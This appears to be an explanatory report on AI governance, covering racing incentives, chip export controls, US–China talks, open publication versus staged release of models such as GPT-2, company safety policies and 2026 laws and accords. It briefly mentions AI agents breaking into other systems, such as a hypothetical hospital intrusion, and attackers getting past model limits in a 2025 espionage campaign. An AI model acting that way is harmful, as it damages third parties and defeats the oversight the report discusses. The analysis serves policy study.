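The model doesn't distinguish responsible teams from irresponsible ones, because every team follows the same rule. The leader spends its whole lead on safety because it can't spend it on anything else. A real company could use its lead to earn money, and a real government could use it to gain military power. People who rely on a responsible leader therefore need a way to make it spend the lead on safety.

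Officials need to avoid creating the emergency they fear. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that they might accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI if the alternative were falling behind a rival. Both sides can reach that conclusion if each considers itself responsible and the other dangerous.

### Chip export controls

Export controls are the clearest attempt to preserve a lead through policy. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. On 16 November 2026 it tightened the controls to stop Chinese companies from using the chips in other countries' data centers. According to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, exporters now need licenses to ship the chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, though companies headquartered in the United States are exempt. China's commerce ministry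 threatened countermeasures. The same week, President Trump suggested that China might be able to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced.

A government that gives up chip sales to keep a rival two or three years behind cares about relative advantage, which is what Dafoe meant by a race. The controls are therefore good evidence that officials think they are in one. They are weaker evidence that a larger lead makes AI safer, because the licensing rules govern who gets the chips and do not require American companies to use any extra time for testing. China's reaction also suggests that the controls increase hostility, although nobody can say whether that harm is larger than the benefit.

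### The 2026 calls to pace development

In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for slowing the development of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh report that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon expressed support, and that more than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", urging the American government to back an international effort to develop the tools for such a slowdown. They also describe critics' warnings that government intervention could mainly protect the leading companies.

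If companies believed racing was harmless, their leaders would have had little reason to welcome the proposal, so their support is some evidence that they see a drawback to going so fast. But public support commits a company to very little, and a leading company may benefit if everyone slows down while it is ahead. The better test is whether a company slows down when it could have kept its pace.

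In Gan's model, a single lab that slows down achieves much less than a rule that binds every lab, because its rivals slow down only partially. He applied the same reasoning to the voluntary White House accord that six companies signed on 29 September 2026. The accord includes safety controls and audits but does not limit how fast companies develop AI, so each company still has as much to gain from speeding up. Audits could make development safer, but in his model even a large increase in safety research reduces risk much less than a common limit on speed. If every lab raises the share of computing power it devotes to safety from 5 to 25 percent, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to about 54 percent.

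### The US–China dialogue

The two governments have begun to talk about some of these dangers. On 20 September 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed that the two countries set up a system for alerting each other to AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that chip controls were not part of the talks. Five days later, at the end of Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the White House announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements. The main difference is that the American statement uses "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, where the Chinese one uses "AI".

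The channel will need more work before it is useful. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo said each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which ones to share. If an AI agent accidentally broke into a hospital's computers, for example, the other country would want to know quickly that it was not an attack. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September results might be close to the most that the two countries' relations allowed. China was behind but close enough to believe it could catch up, which made cooperation harder.

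Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). This is broader than the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons. But Rediff also quoted a more general account from the Chinese news agency Xinhua, which mentioned preventing security risks and keeping AI under human control. Neither side could use Bessent's description to check whether the other was complying.

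On the same day, Trump told other Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States led the world in superintelligence and would not allow any "globalist regulation" to control it, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). Race rhetoric and some cooperation can evidently coexist, which counts against the strongest fears about the rhetoric. However, the two governments have so far agreed on matters where neither gives up much advantage, and not on chips or the speed of development, where one side's gain is more plainly the other's loss.

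### Evidence that a race costs safety

Fast progress alone does not prove that companies are racing, since a monopoly might also hurry to sell a profitable product. Companies are racing only if they speed up because of a rival. Researchers could look for this response after a surprise, such as an unexpectedly strong model from a competitor, and compare companies that sell similar products with those that don't.

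To show that the race reduces safety, they would also need records of what companies gave up. Useful measures include the days between the end of training and release, the share of computing power used for safety research, and the number of releases that safety staff delayed. Suppose a company's testing time falls from 90 days to 45 after a rival's launch. If testing time falls by the same amount at a company that doesn't compete with that rival, better testing tools may be the cause. If it stays at 90 days there, competition is the more likely cause. Most of these records are private, and Fudenberg and Koh note that companies often keep their most advanced capabilities private too, so outsiders can't easily tell how close a race is.

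The effect of the word "race" would be cheaper to study. Fernández Domingos and Han told their participants that the game was about AI development. Other researchers could keep the same payoffs but describe the game to half the participants as a race and to the rest as a shared research effort. If the first group chose unsafe development more often, the difference would be due to the description alone. Officials and company managers would be better participants than the general public, because their choices are the ones that worried Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh.

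## Dispute over publishing AI research openly

A developer that publishes its methods helps its rivals catch up, so people who worried about a race had to decide how much AI research should be public. Supporters of openness expected it to spread the benefits of AI and let outsiders check the work. Others feared it would help attackers and leave careful developers with less time.

The founding of OpenAI in 2015 made the question of whether to publish AI research openly pressing. Elon Musk, one of its founders, argued that the best defense against misuse was to give AI to as many people as possible, so that no small group could dominate everyone else. In *Clopen AI*, Krakovna (2016) considered the fear of concentrated power justified but reported disagreement about openness inside and outside the AI safety community.

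### Bostrom's analysis

Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* appeared in the journal *Global Policy* in 2017, after his institute had issued an earlier version as a technical report (Bostrom 2016). As far as he knew, it was the first academic work on the question. He argued that the effects of openness depend on what a developer shares.

| What a developer shares | Main benefit | Main danger | Bostrom's view |
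|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific ideas and source code | Useful AI spreads and improves faster | A closer race as superintelligence approaches | Good for now, possibly dangerous later |
| Data | Much the same as for code | Loss of users' privacy as well | Similar to code |
| Safety techniques | Every developer can use them, and outsiders can improve them | They may reveal other technical secrets | Good if they reveal little else |
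| Capabilities and expected progress | Governments and the public can prepare | Rivals may race harder | Mixed |
| Goals and plans | Rivals and the public have more reason to trust the project | Few | Generally welcome |

In the short term, making code free benefits more people, since copying software costs almost nothing. Over a longer period, companies might invest less in research if competitors can copy the results. But they would still have reasons to invest, since an inventor gets a head start and talented researchers prefer employers who let them publish. Bostrom concluded that a single laboratory would probably speed up progress by sharing more of its basic research, while a rule that forced everyone to share could speed it up or slow it down. He expected faster progress to do more good than harm at first, for example by reducing the 1.2 million deaths a year on the world's roads.

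His main worry was about the last stage before superintelligence. Suppose a developer has a working system but needs six more months to build and test its controls. If its rivals are a year behind, it can finish that work and still be first. If they have the same code and are only three months behind, one of them may overtake it with a system without those controls. The leader would also have to choose between safety and staying ahead if safety made its system run a hundred times slower.

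This argument depends on whether a leader would spend its lead on safety and on when developers can do the safety work. If they can do most of it years earlier on weaker systems, openness does less harm and outside help is more valuable. Bostrom thought outsiders might be especially useful in safety work, because a team can more easily fool itself about whether its AI is safe than about whether it works.

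Openness could also prevent a monopoly, as Musk hoped. Bostrom illustrated one reason with a deliberately simple model in which AI requires several separate ideas. If a lone researcher has a 10 percent chance of finding any one idea in a given period, a group of ten has a chance of 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent.

- If AI requires three ideas and everyone works in secret, the lone researcher has a 0.1 percent chance of finding them all. The group has a 28 percent chance, more than 270 times as high.
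- If other people have already published two of the ideas, the chances are 10 percent and 65 percent, so the group is only 6.5 times as likely to succeed.

If ideas are the scarce input, publication helps small teams, though the small team that finds the last idea might then control the result. If computing power is scarce, the advantage goes to the governments and companies that can afford the most computers once everyone has the same algorithms. Bostrom did not know which input would be scarce, so he could not say whether openness would help or hurt those who already hold power. He also doubted that many competing AI systems would keep one another in check, since systems built from the same public code might share the same flaw.

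Whether open publication is desirable also depends on a person's values. Almost 1 percent of the world's population dies each year, so someone who cares mainly about people alive today has a strong reason to want AI sooner. Someone who gives future generations equal weight should care more about avoiding extinction, and Bostrom tentatively judged the closer race between developers to be harmful on that view.

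A project could try to get the benefits of both policies by starting open and closing later. Bostrom thought this might work, because whatever researchers published early would probably have spread anyway by the time it mattered. But if a developer can stop sharing whenever it likes, its early openness is not a credible promise to share advanced AI.

### Proposals in the malicious use report

Brundage and colleagues were more concerned about attackers than about rival developers. They described a range of openness that runs from a vague description of a result, through an outline of the algorithm, to source code, trained models and tutorials. The more a researcher shares, the less skill someone else needs to reproduce the result. One of their examples was software that imitates a particular person's voice, which could help criminals commit fraud. They suggested exploring three ways to handle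 such research:

- **Risk assessment before publication.** The researchers would consider what people could do with the software if it were widely available. They might then publish their results but delay the trained model until banks had changed how they identify callers.
- **Restricted sharing.** They could give the software only to organizations that met agreed security standards and perhaps accepted random inspections.
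- **Access through a central provider.** Customers would use the software on the provider's computers without receiving a copy. The provider could ban fraud in its terms and limit how many recordings each customer made.

The first arrangement requires someone to decide when a delay should end. Brundage and colleagues imagined institutions that would hold back a paper until defenders were ready, while ensuring its authors still got credit for being first.

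The report acknowledged problems with central access. An attacker might copy a model by querying it repeatedly, and cheaper computing could let more people build their own. A few providers would also gain a great deal of power over everyone else. The report warned against simply copying past controls on cryptography. Like AI, cryptography consists of algorithms that run on ordinary computers and have many legitimate uses, and governments had struggled to regulate it through export controls.

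### GPT-2 and the argument from computer security

OpenAI tried a version of these ideas in February 2019. It announced GPT-2, a program that writes coherent paragraphs, but at first released only the smallest of four versions. It feared that people would use the larger ones to produce fake news, impersonate others in emails or automate online abuse.

Many critics borrowed their arguments from computer security, where experts distrust "security through obscurity", the hope that attackers will not learn how a system works. People who find a flaw in software usually warn its maker, often wait only about a month, and then publish. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) traces how AI researchers applied this practice to text generators. A University of Washington team built Grover, a program that writes fake news, partly so that others could learn to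 detect fake news. Richard Socher of Salesforce first criticized OpenAI for delaying the release of GPT-2, arguing that such models were not dangerous. When his own team published one, he accepted that they were dangerous and gave this as a reason to share them. Two master's students at Brown University released a copy of GPT-2 to show that withholding it was futile.

Shevlane and Dafoe asked whether the comparison with software flaws was sound. Publication helps attackers most when they are skilled enough to use a discovery but could not have made it themselves. It helps defenders only if they can do something with the knowledge at a reasonable cost:

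- A software company can often fix a flaw within weeks and send the fix to its users automatically.
- In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. According to him, the only simple and complete remedy was to stop using a master key system, which is expensive and slow.
- Criminals used AI to fake a chief executive's voice on the telephone. People recognize one another by voice all the time, and nobody can send out an update that changes the habit.

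They concluded that publication would harm security more than help it in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security. They also rejected the excuse that another team would soon publish the same thing, and said researchers should instead ask what policy they would want the whole field to follow.

Their examples make a good case against assuming that publication favors defense. But they did not count how many AI papers help attackers more and how many help defenders more, and they deliberately left out benefits unrelated to security, such as scientific progress and public scrutiny of laboratories. Those benefits could justify publishing some research even if it helps attackers slightly more than defenders.

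### Results of the staged release

OpenAI released the larger versions of GPT-2 in May, August and November 2019. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) described what the company learned in those nine months. It monitored websites and forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organizing hate campaigns. Some people on them discussed misusing GPT-2, but they seemed to lack the skills or plans to do it, and these discussions had declined by mid-May.

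OpenAI also gave four outside institutions access for research. At Cornell, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain found that readers considered fake news from the second-smallest version credible about 66 percent of the time, compared with about 75 percent for the two largest versions, which was similar to real *New York Times* articles. The researchers had picked the most readable samples, so the results show the models at their best. A follow-up without handpicking found little difference between the two largest versions. This made the final release easier to justify, because the release gave attackers only slightly more than they already had.

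OpenAI's best detector identified text from the largest version of GPT-2 with about 95 percent accuracy. If it were wrong equally often about human and machine writing, it would mislabel 50,000 of every million posts written by people. The Washington team had also found that attackers could use a detector to discard their most obvious fakes, leaving fakes that were harder to catch.

Little misuse was visible, which may have been because the danger was small, the delay helped, or GPT-2 was too hard to control to be worth the trouble. OpenAI could not easily observe governments or sophisticated criminals, and nobody could know what would have happened after an immediate release. Solaiman and colleagues also conceded that OpenAI could not keep GPT-2 secret once it had described the model and released a small version, because determined people could build the rest. The students' copy had appeared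 less than nine months after the announcement. Another student, Connor Leahy in Munich, had planned to publish his copy but changed his mind after talking to researchers, so persuasion had some effect even without a rule.

Staged release has two further weaknesses. First, the model can leak. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022 through a service it controlled, but the trained model leaked 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). Second, the developer chooses who gets early access, and testers may fear losing it if they report bad news. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) therefore proposed that a neutral board choose the testers.

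### Paid access and open-weight models

In June 2020 OpenAI introduced its first commercial product, according to Vanian (2020) in *Buzzy research lab OpenAI debuts first product*. Customers could use the company's new model, GPT-3, through an interface to OpenAI's computers, but could not download it. Brundage and colleagues had discussed this kind of central access. OpenAI later told an American government agency that two of its reasons were that sales would pay for research and that it could respond to misuse more easily than if it had published the model. Because both reasons favored the same policy, it is difficult to tell how much safety contributed to the decision.

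In September 2020, OpenAI (2020) announced that it had licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft for Microsoft's own products, an example of what critics of concentrated power had feared.

Brundage and colleagues predicted that developers and regulators would increasingly limit access to powerful AI. The shift to paid interfaces supports this prediction, as do Anthropic's limits on the help its models give with biological work. A company can enforce such limits only while the model stays on computers it controls, and even then some attackers get around them, as the 2025 espionage campaign showed.

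Other developers released open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. A bank, for example, can use such a model without sending customers' data to another company, and independent researchers can examine it directly. According to Fortune (2025), competition from the Chinese company DeepSeek had reduced OpenAI's lead by April 2025, and Sam Altman had said that OpenAI was on the "wrong side of history" over open source. OpenAI was by then planning its own open-weight model.

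Some developers test open-weight models less thoroughly than others before release. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* reports that DeepSeek and Alibaba published open-weight models within weeks of another developer's, with similar abilities but no comparable safety evaluations. It also cites a warning from the International AI Safety Report that future releases would probably help even moderately skilled people carry out cyberattacks. To judge how much an open model adds to that danger, researchers need to compare what people can do with it to what the same people could already do with closed models and the internet.

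The 2018 report also predicted that limits on sharing code would not fully succeed, because some people would ignore them and others would steal what they wanted. The Stable Diffusion leak fits that prediction, but open-weight models spread mainly because companies chose to publish them. A developer that withholds a dangerous capability therefore protects people only until someone else releases a comparable model.

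Bostrom's prediction that openness would produce a closer race is harder to test. DeepSeek's progress is consistent with it, but a company can also catch up through its own discoveries and spending. He was right that a project could start open and close later, as OpenAI did within five years of its founding. This also supports his point about credibility, since the company withheld GPT-3 even though its founders had promised to put AI in as many hands as possible.

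## Dispute over who should govern AI

When OpenAI withheld its larger GPT-2 models, one company decided which models everyone else could use. Early authors disagreed about who should make such decisions, and they gave four answers: developers and researchers who follow shared norms, agencies and courts, governments acting for national security, and some authority able to decide quickly for the whole world. Few wanted to rely on only one of these, but each group expected a different institution to do most of the governing.

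### The four answers

The best-known statement of shared norms is the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), a list of 23 principles from the conference in California that January. The institute asked attendees for their views beforehand and drew up a draft. According to New Atlas' *Move over Asimov* (2017), a principle stayed on the list only if 90 percent of the scientists agreed to it. One principle is that teams should "actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards". Another is that systems that improve or copy themselves should be strictly controlled.

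The best reason to rely on developers is that they see a dangerous result first and can stop work the same day. The Asilomar signatories feared a race between teams. Brundage and colleagues, who also asked researchers to take more responsibility, feared bad laws written by officials who did not understand the technology. The 90 percent rule helps to explain why so many people could sign the Asilomar principles and why the principles are vague. Signatories did not have to agree on what counts as a strict control or who would check it.

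The legal scholars preferred agencies and courts, which can force a company to hand over information and pay the people it injures. Scherer feared that victims would have nobody to sue, and Tutt feared that government would act only after a disaster.

The national security analysts saw the state as the natural authority, since it has intelligence services and armed forces and is responsible for defending its citizens. Most feared that a rival would get ahead, though Danzig worried more about accidents. Their aim of keeping an American lead is hard to reconcile with the last Asilomar principle, under which superintelligence should benefit all humanity "rather than one state or organization".

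Bostrom and colleagues wanted "some agency (individual or collective, centralized or distributed)" to govern the transition to superintelligence, but they did not say who should have the power to do so. They most feared a catastrophe that nobody had the power to stop, even though everyone saw it coming. The strongest argument for giving such an agency worldwide reach is that one country cannot contain a danger that any other country can create.

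### Expertise, speed, accountability and reach

Developers have the most expertise, and governments often have to rely on it. In November 2026, members of both parties in the US House of Representatives formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), when an AI system malfunctions, they plan to ask their contacts in industry, government and the intelligence agencies why. This is sensible, but legislators may then learn about a company's accident partly from other people in its industry.

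Companies can also change their rules faster than governments can, though this lets them weaken the rules as quickly as they strengthen them. When the European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, the Act had no rules for general-purpose models, the kind that power chatbots. Legislators added them later, and the Commission could enforce them only from August 2026. Anthropic revised its safety policy four times between 2 April and 8 July 2026, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

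Accountability is a reason to have elected governments govern AI, since voters can remove them. In an NBC exit poll during the American midterm elections of November 2026, more than half of voters said that AI and data centers had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. The question combined two subjects, so some of those voters may have cared more about electricity bills than dangerous models. Still, they could act on their concern by voting, which they could not do with a company's board or the global agency in the desiderata paper.

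The best argument for governing AI above the level of a single country is that its effects cross borders. A model trained in California can harm someone in Kenya, who has no vote in California. A developer's own safeguards apply wherever people use its model, but they don't restrain competitors that have none. Partly for this reason, later researchers paid more attention to how to divide the work of governance among different actors. Maas's 2023 review, *Advanced AI governance*, lists the actors who could influence AI, including laboratories, chip suppliers, standards bodies and governments, and the "levers" available to each.

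### Company safety policies

Company promises became more specific in 2023. That September, eight companies joined an earlier group in promising to test AI systems' security internally and externally before releasing them, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

A week later, Anthropic adopted the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which defined levels of AI capability and the protections each would require. If a model was about to reach a level for which the company had no adequate protection, Anthropic would pause training. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, under which the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if capabilities advanced faster than safety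 procedures. The policy was much more precise than anything in the Asilomar principles, because outsiders could in principle tell whether the company had kept its word.

Anthropic dropped that commitment in version 3.0, on 24 February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company's main reason was a collective action problem, since the danger depends on what every leading developer does and a company that stopped alone would fall behind. Anthropic also blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. This reasoning is coherent and resembles the 2013 racing model, but competition was already expected in 2023. A promise to pause matters only when pausing would put a company at a disadvantage, and Anthropic withdrew its promise because of that disadvantage.

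The new policy relies more on disclosure. It requires regular risk reports and provides for outside reviewers to examine them. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the company's public mission, the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers (Anthropic describes both changes on its policy page). This makes it harder for managers to pick a friendly reviewer, though the trust is still part of the company's governance.

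According to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word, and some concluded that no laboratory's safety commitments were worth anything. Later events make that conclusion look too strong. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models. It had also delayed early training of its next model from November to January, and it would wait 14 days before using newly trained AI to research future models. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company was using the extra six weeks to move technical staff to safety and security work.

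Anthropic paused training nine months after it gave up its promise to do so. Amodei said the delay was a precaution and not a response to a particular danger. But the company chose when the pause began and can choose when it ends. It had sold shares to the public for the first time only 11 days earlier, and investors may be less patient with the next delay.

Amodei did not think such steps were enough. In the same essay he called for mandatory testing by government agencies or third parties, and for risk assessments that also cover models a company uses only internally. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he wrote that the risks depend on the choices of both the people who build AI and "the societies that govern it". In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objected that Anthropic is itself racing toward superintelligence while trying to set an example, and so encourages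 others to race.

### Early legal designs and enacted laws

The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. In the United States, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most advanced models, known as frontier models. California's took effect in January 2026, and New York's is due to follow in January 2027. The table compares the European rules and California's law with the agencies that Scherer and Tutt proposed.

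| Feature | Scherer, 2016 | Tutt, 2017 | EU rules for general-purpose models | California's frontier law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | Whatever meets the agency's definition of AI | Algorithms that are hard to predict or explain, especially in dangerous uses | General-purpose models, with extra duties normally starting at 10²⁵ training operations | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties for developers earning over $500 million a year |
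| Approval before release | Optional certificate | Compulsory for the most dangerous uses | None | None |
| Disclosure | Source code and test results, to the agency | Anything from a general description to technical details | Technical documents for regulators and a public summary of training data | A public safety plan and a report on each new model |
| Outside testing | The agency runs its own tests | Developers must prove safety to the agency | The Commission can evaluate a model or appoint experts to do so | The largest developers must disclose how far they used outside evaluators |
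| Removal from the market | No power to ban uncertified systems | The agency can forbid sale | The Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model | None |
| Main penalty | Strict liability for uncertified systems | Loss of permission to sell | Up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Up to $1 million per violation |

Lawmakers have adopted disclosure more widely than any other part of the early designs. California requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and New York requires reports within 72 hours. Fines are also common, but their size varies greatly. A company with annual sales of €40 billion could owe €1.2 billion under the European rules, compared with $1 million for a single violation in California. The European fine could change a large company's plans, while California's probably deters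 companies mainly through bad publicity.

Who is covered depends largely on the number of operations used in training, and the thresholds are far apart. A model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations would normally be subject to the extra European duties but not to California's law. The number of operations is easy to check, unlike Tutt's measure of how well people can explain an algorithm. But it is only a rough guide to danger, since a better method may produce the same abilities with less computing.

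None of these four governments requires a license before a company releases a general-purpose model. The nearest European equivalent is an assessment that systems for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, must pass before sale. Companies will usually carry out the assessment themselves, and the EU has postponed the requirement until at least December 2027. The Commission's power to order a recall is closer to what Tutt wanted, but it applies after release, when people may already have been hurt or have copied the model.

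Neither the EU nor California has adopted Scherer's proposal to reduce liability for developers who accept testing. California's law lets the state's attorney general seek fines but gives injured people no new right to compensation. The EU's revised product liability directive, which applies to products sold after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and holds its maker strictly liable for defects. Developers cannot avoid this liability by submitting to tests, so the directive lacks the incentive to seek certification that Scherer proposed.

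American advocates are still asking for some of the missing parts. Lau and colleagues report that Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, calls in a roadmap for liability rules and for government power to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models.

### The White House accord

The Trump administration took a different approach with its September 2026 accord. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vice President Vance, at the signing, praised the preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

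The one-page document commits each company to four layers of control. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes them:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator also assesses the controls.
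4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives the reports and makes sure that someone deals with the problems.

The third layer sounds like Scherer's outside testing, but it is narrower because auditors assess only whether a company's controls are "operating as intended". If a company sets its alarm to go off only after a model has broken into ten outside systems, an auditor could truthfully report that the alarm is operating as intended. The accord also names no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so a company can choose both.

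Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. The signatories accepted that it might make sense to turn the measures into law later. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the White House meeting but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

On 3 December, the companies that signed the accord agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also "will aim" to have their board committees meet by 31 January. Auditors may therefore start work a month before the minimum standards exist. But outsiders can now see whether the companies meet these deadlines, which they could not do in September.

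Trump also set up a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its task is to coordinate the federal government so that America keeps its lead, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci* (2026). Most security analysts in 2017 and 2018 had a similar aim. But Allen and Chan also wanted the government to build its own safety organizations, while the accord leaves most safety work to the companies.

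### State and federal authority in the United States

The same administration has tried to stop states from regulating AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws. In February 2026 the White House told Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill by Doug Fiefia, a fellow Republican, that would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) notes that the bill had passed a House committee without dissent before it died in the Senate.

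State laws can be as impermanent as company promises. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, then faced lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, the state replaced the law with a version that a privacy group said removed many safety and testing requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Unlike a change to company policy, this change required elected legislators to vote in public.

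Congress is considering a federal law, the FRONTIER Act, for developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. As introduced in July 2026, it would have barred states from adding their own duties on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) describes a November proposal by the bill's Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, to make the federal rules a minimum that states could exceed. If the federal deadline for reporting an incident were 15 days, New York could keep its 72-hour deadline, but another state could not keep a 30-day one. If that state also required yearly audits, judging whether its law as a whole met the federal minimum would be harder.

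Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, which makes a law with a federal minimum more likely to pass. But they are well short of the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto, and the bill's Republican co-author had not yet accepted the changes.

At a debate on 1 December, Fiefia suggested dividing responsibility by how far the harm reaches. States would handle fraud, deepfakes and children's safety online, and the federal government would handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. Matt Schruers, who represents technology companies, replied that conflicting state rules are costly, especially for small businesses. He gave the example of laws that require websites to verify users' ages while restricting the personal data they can keep to do it. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports that all the panelists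 thought AI needed more oversight. Fiefia's division fits the problem well, but Congress has not yet passed a law on catastrophic risks, so states that want protection from them have had to write their own.

### Influence and resemblance

Of the early texts, the Asilomar principles were the weakest legally but have the clearest documented influence. In 2018 California's legislature passed a resolution supporting them, which imposed no duties on anyone. The state's 2025 frontier AI law draws more directly on an expert report that Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned after his 2024 veto of a stricter bill that would have required yearly outside audits.

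Some of the same people were involved throughout the dispute. Amodei, who co-wrote the 2018 report on malicious use, signed the White House accord eight years later. This shows that he gained influence, but not that the report persuaded anyone in government.

There is good evidence that later AI laws resemble what Scherer and Tutt proposed, but little evidence that their articles influenced those laws. Other scholars read the articles, and Bostrom and colleagues cited Scherer's as an example of work on domestic regulation. But the EU based much of its AI Act on its existing product safety laws, which already used technical documents, assessments and recalls for goods such as machinery and medical devices. Tutt had borrowed from drug regulation, so he and the European drafters could have arrived at similar powers independently. Stronger evidence of influence would be a draft bill, hearing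 or staff memo that relied on one of the articles. Neither article was the source of the training thresholds that decide which developers have the heaviest duties in Europe and California.

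## Which questions lasted and which faded

This section counts a question from 2016 to 2018 as having lasted if it appears again in later agendas by different authors, and if an institution, law or dataset now exists that can help to answer it. The first condition is not enough alone, because researchers can go on asking a question for years without checking whether it is still important. The second condition favors questions that are easy to administer, since a government can set up a survey or a reporting rule more easily than it can agree with its rivals on who should hold power. A question may therefore fail the test and still matter a great deal.

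### The later agendas

Matthijs Maas's 2023 review, *Advanced AI governance*, sorts the field's work into research that clarifies the problem, research on who could act and how, and concrete policy proposals. Maas found more organized work on the problem than on proposals, six years after Flynn argued that most policy would have to wait. He estimated that he had captured at best about 70 percent of the work on many questions, and noted that much of the important work is unpublished.

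In 2024 Anka Reuel, Ben Bucknall and colleagues listed open problems in technical AI governance, meaning technical tools that help people govern AI. One is how a regulator could check which data a developer used to train a model. The International AI Safety Report, whose second edition appeared in February 2026, instead summarizes the evidence for governments and makes no policy recommendations. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and more than 30 countries and international organizations nominated its advisory panel.

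Two agendas from 2025 return to extreme risks. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of Forethought, a research group in Oxford, set out the challenges that very rapid AI progress would bring, including concentrated power and the treatment of digital minds. Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit, listed research questions for four possible futures, ranging from light regulation to an internationally agreed halt.

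These documents are less independent of the early texts than their dates suggest. Dafoe singled out Maas for his help with the 2018 agenda and also thanked Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. Bucknall worked at GovAI, the center Dafoe had directed. Open Philanthropy has funded both GovAI and MIRI. The readers overlap too. Dafoe wrote for people who already gave priority to extreme stakes, many of them in the effective altruism movement, which MacAskill helped to found. If a question appears in the 2018 agenda and four later ones, but three of the later writers took it from the 2018 agenda, a reader has only two independent judgments that it is important. The International AI Safety Report comes closest to an outside check, because governments chose its advisers.

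### Verdicts on fourteen questions

In the table, "answered" means events or evidence have largely settled a question. "Built into institutions" means a law, a public body or a regular source of data now deals with it, even if nobody has a final answer. "Still open" means later authors ask the question but nothing yet exists that could settle it. "Faded" means later authors have mostly replaced the question with a different one.

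| Question | Who asked it early | Verdict | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| When will machines outperform people at every task? | Oxford researchers | Built into institutions | Researchers repeat surveys and tests, but forecasts still differ by decades. |
| In what order will separate narrow systems arrive? | Oxford researchers | Faded | General-purpose models acquired many abilities together. |
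| Will attackers use AI? | Security researchers | Answered | They do, though nobody knows how often. |
| Does a close race make AI less safe? | Oxford researchers | Still open | Models disagree, and there is little evidence from real companies. |
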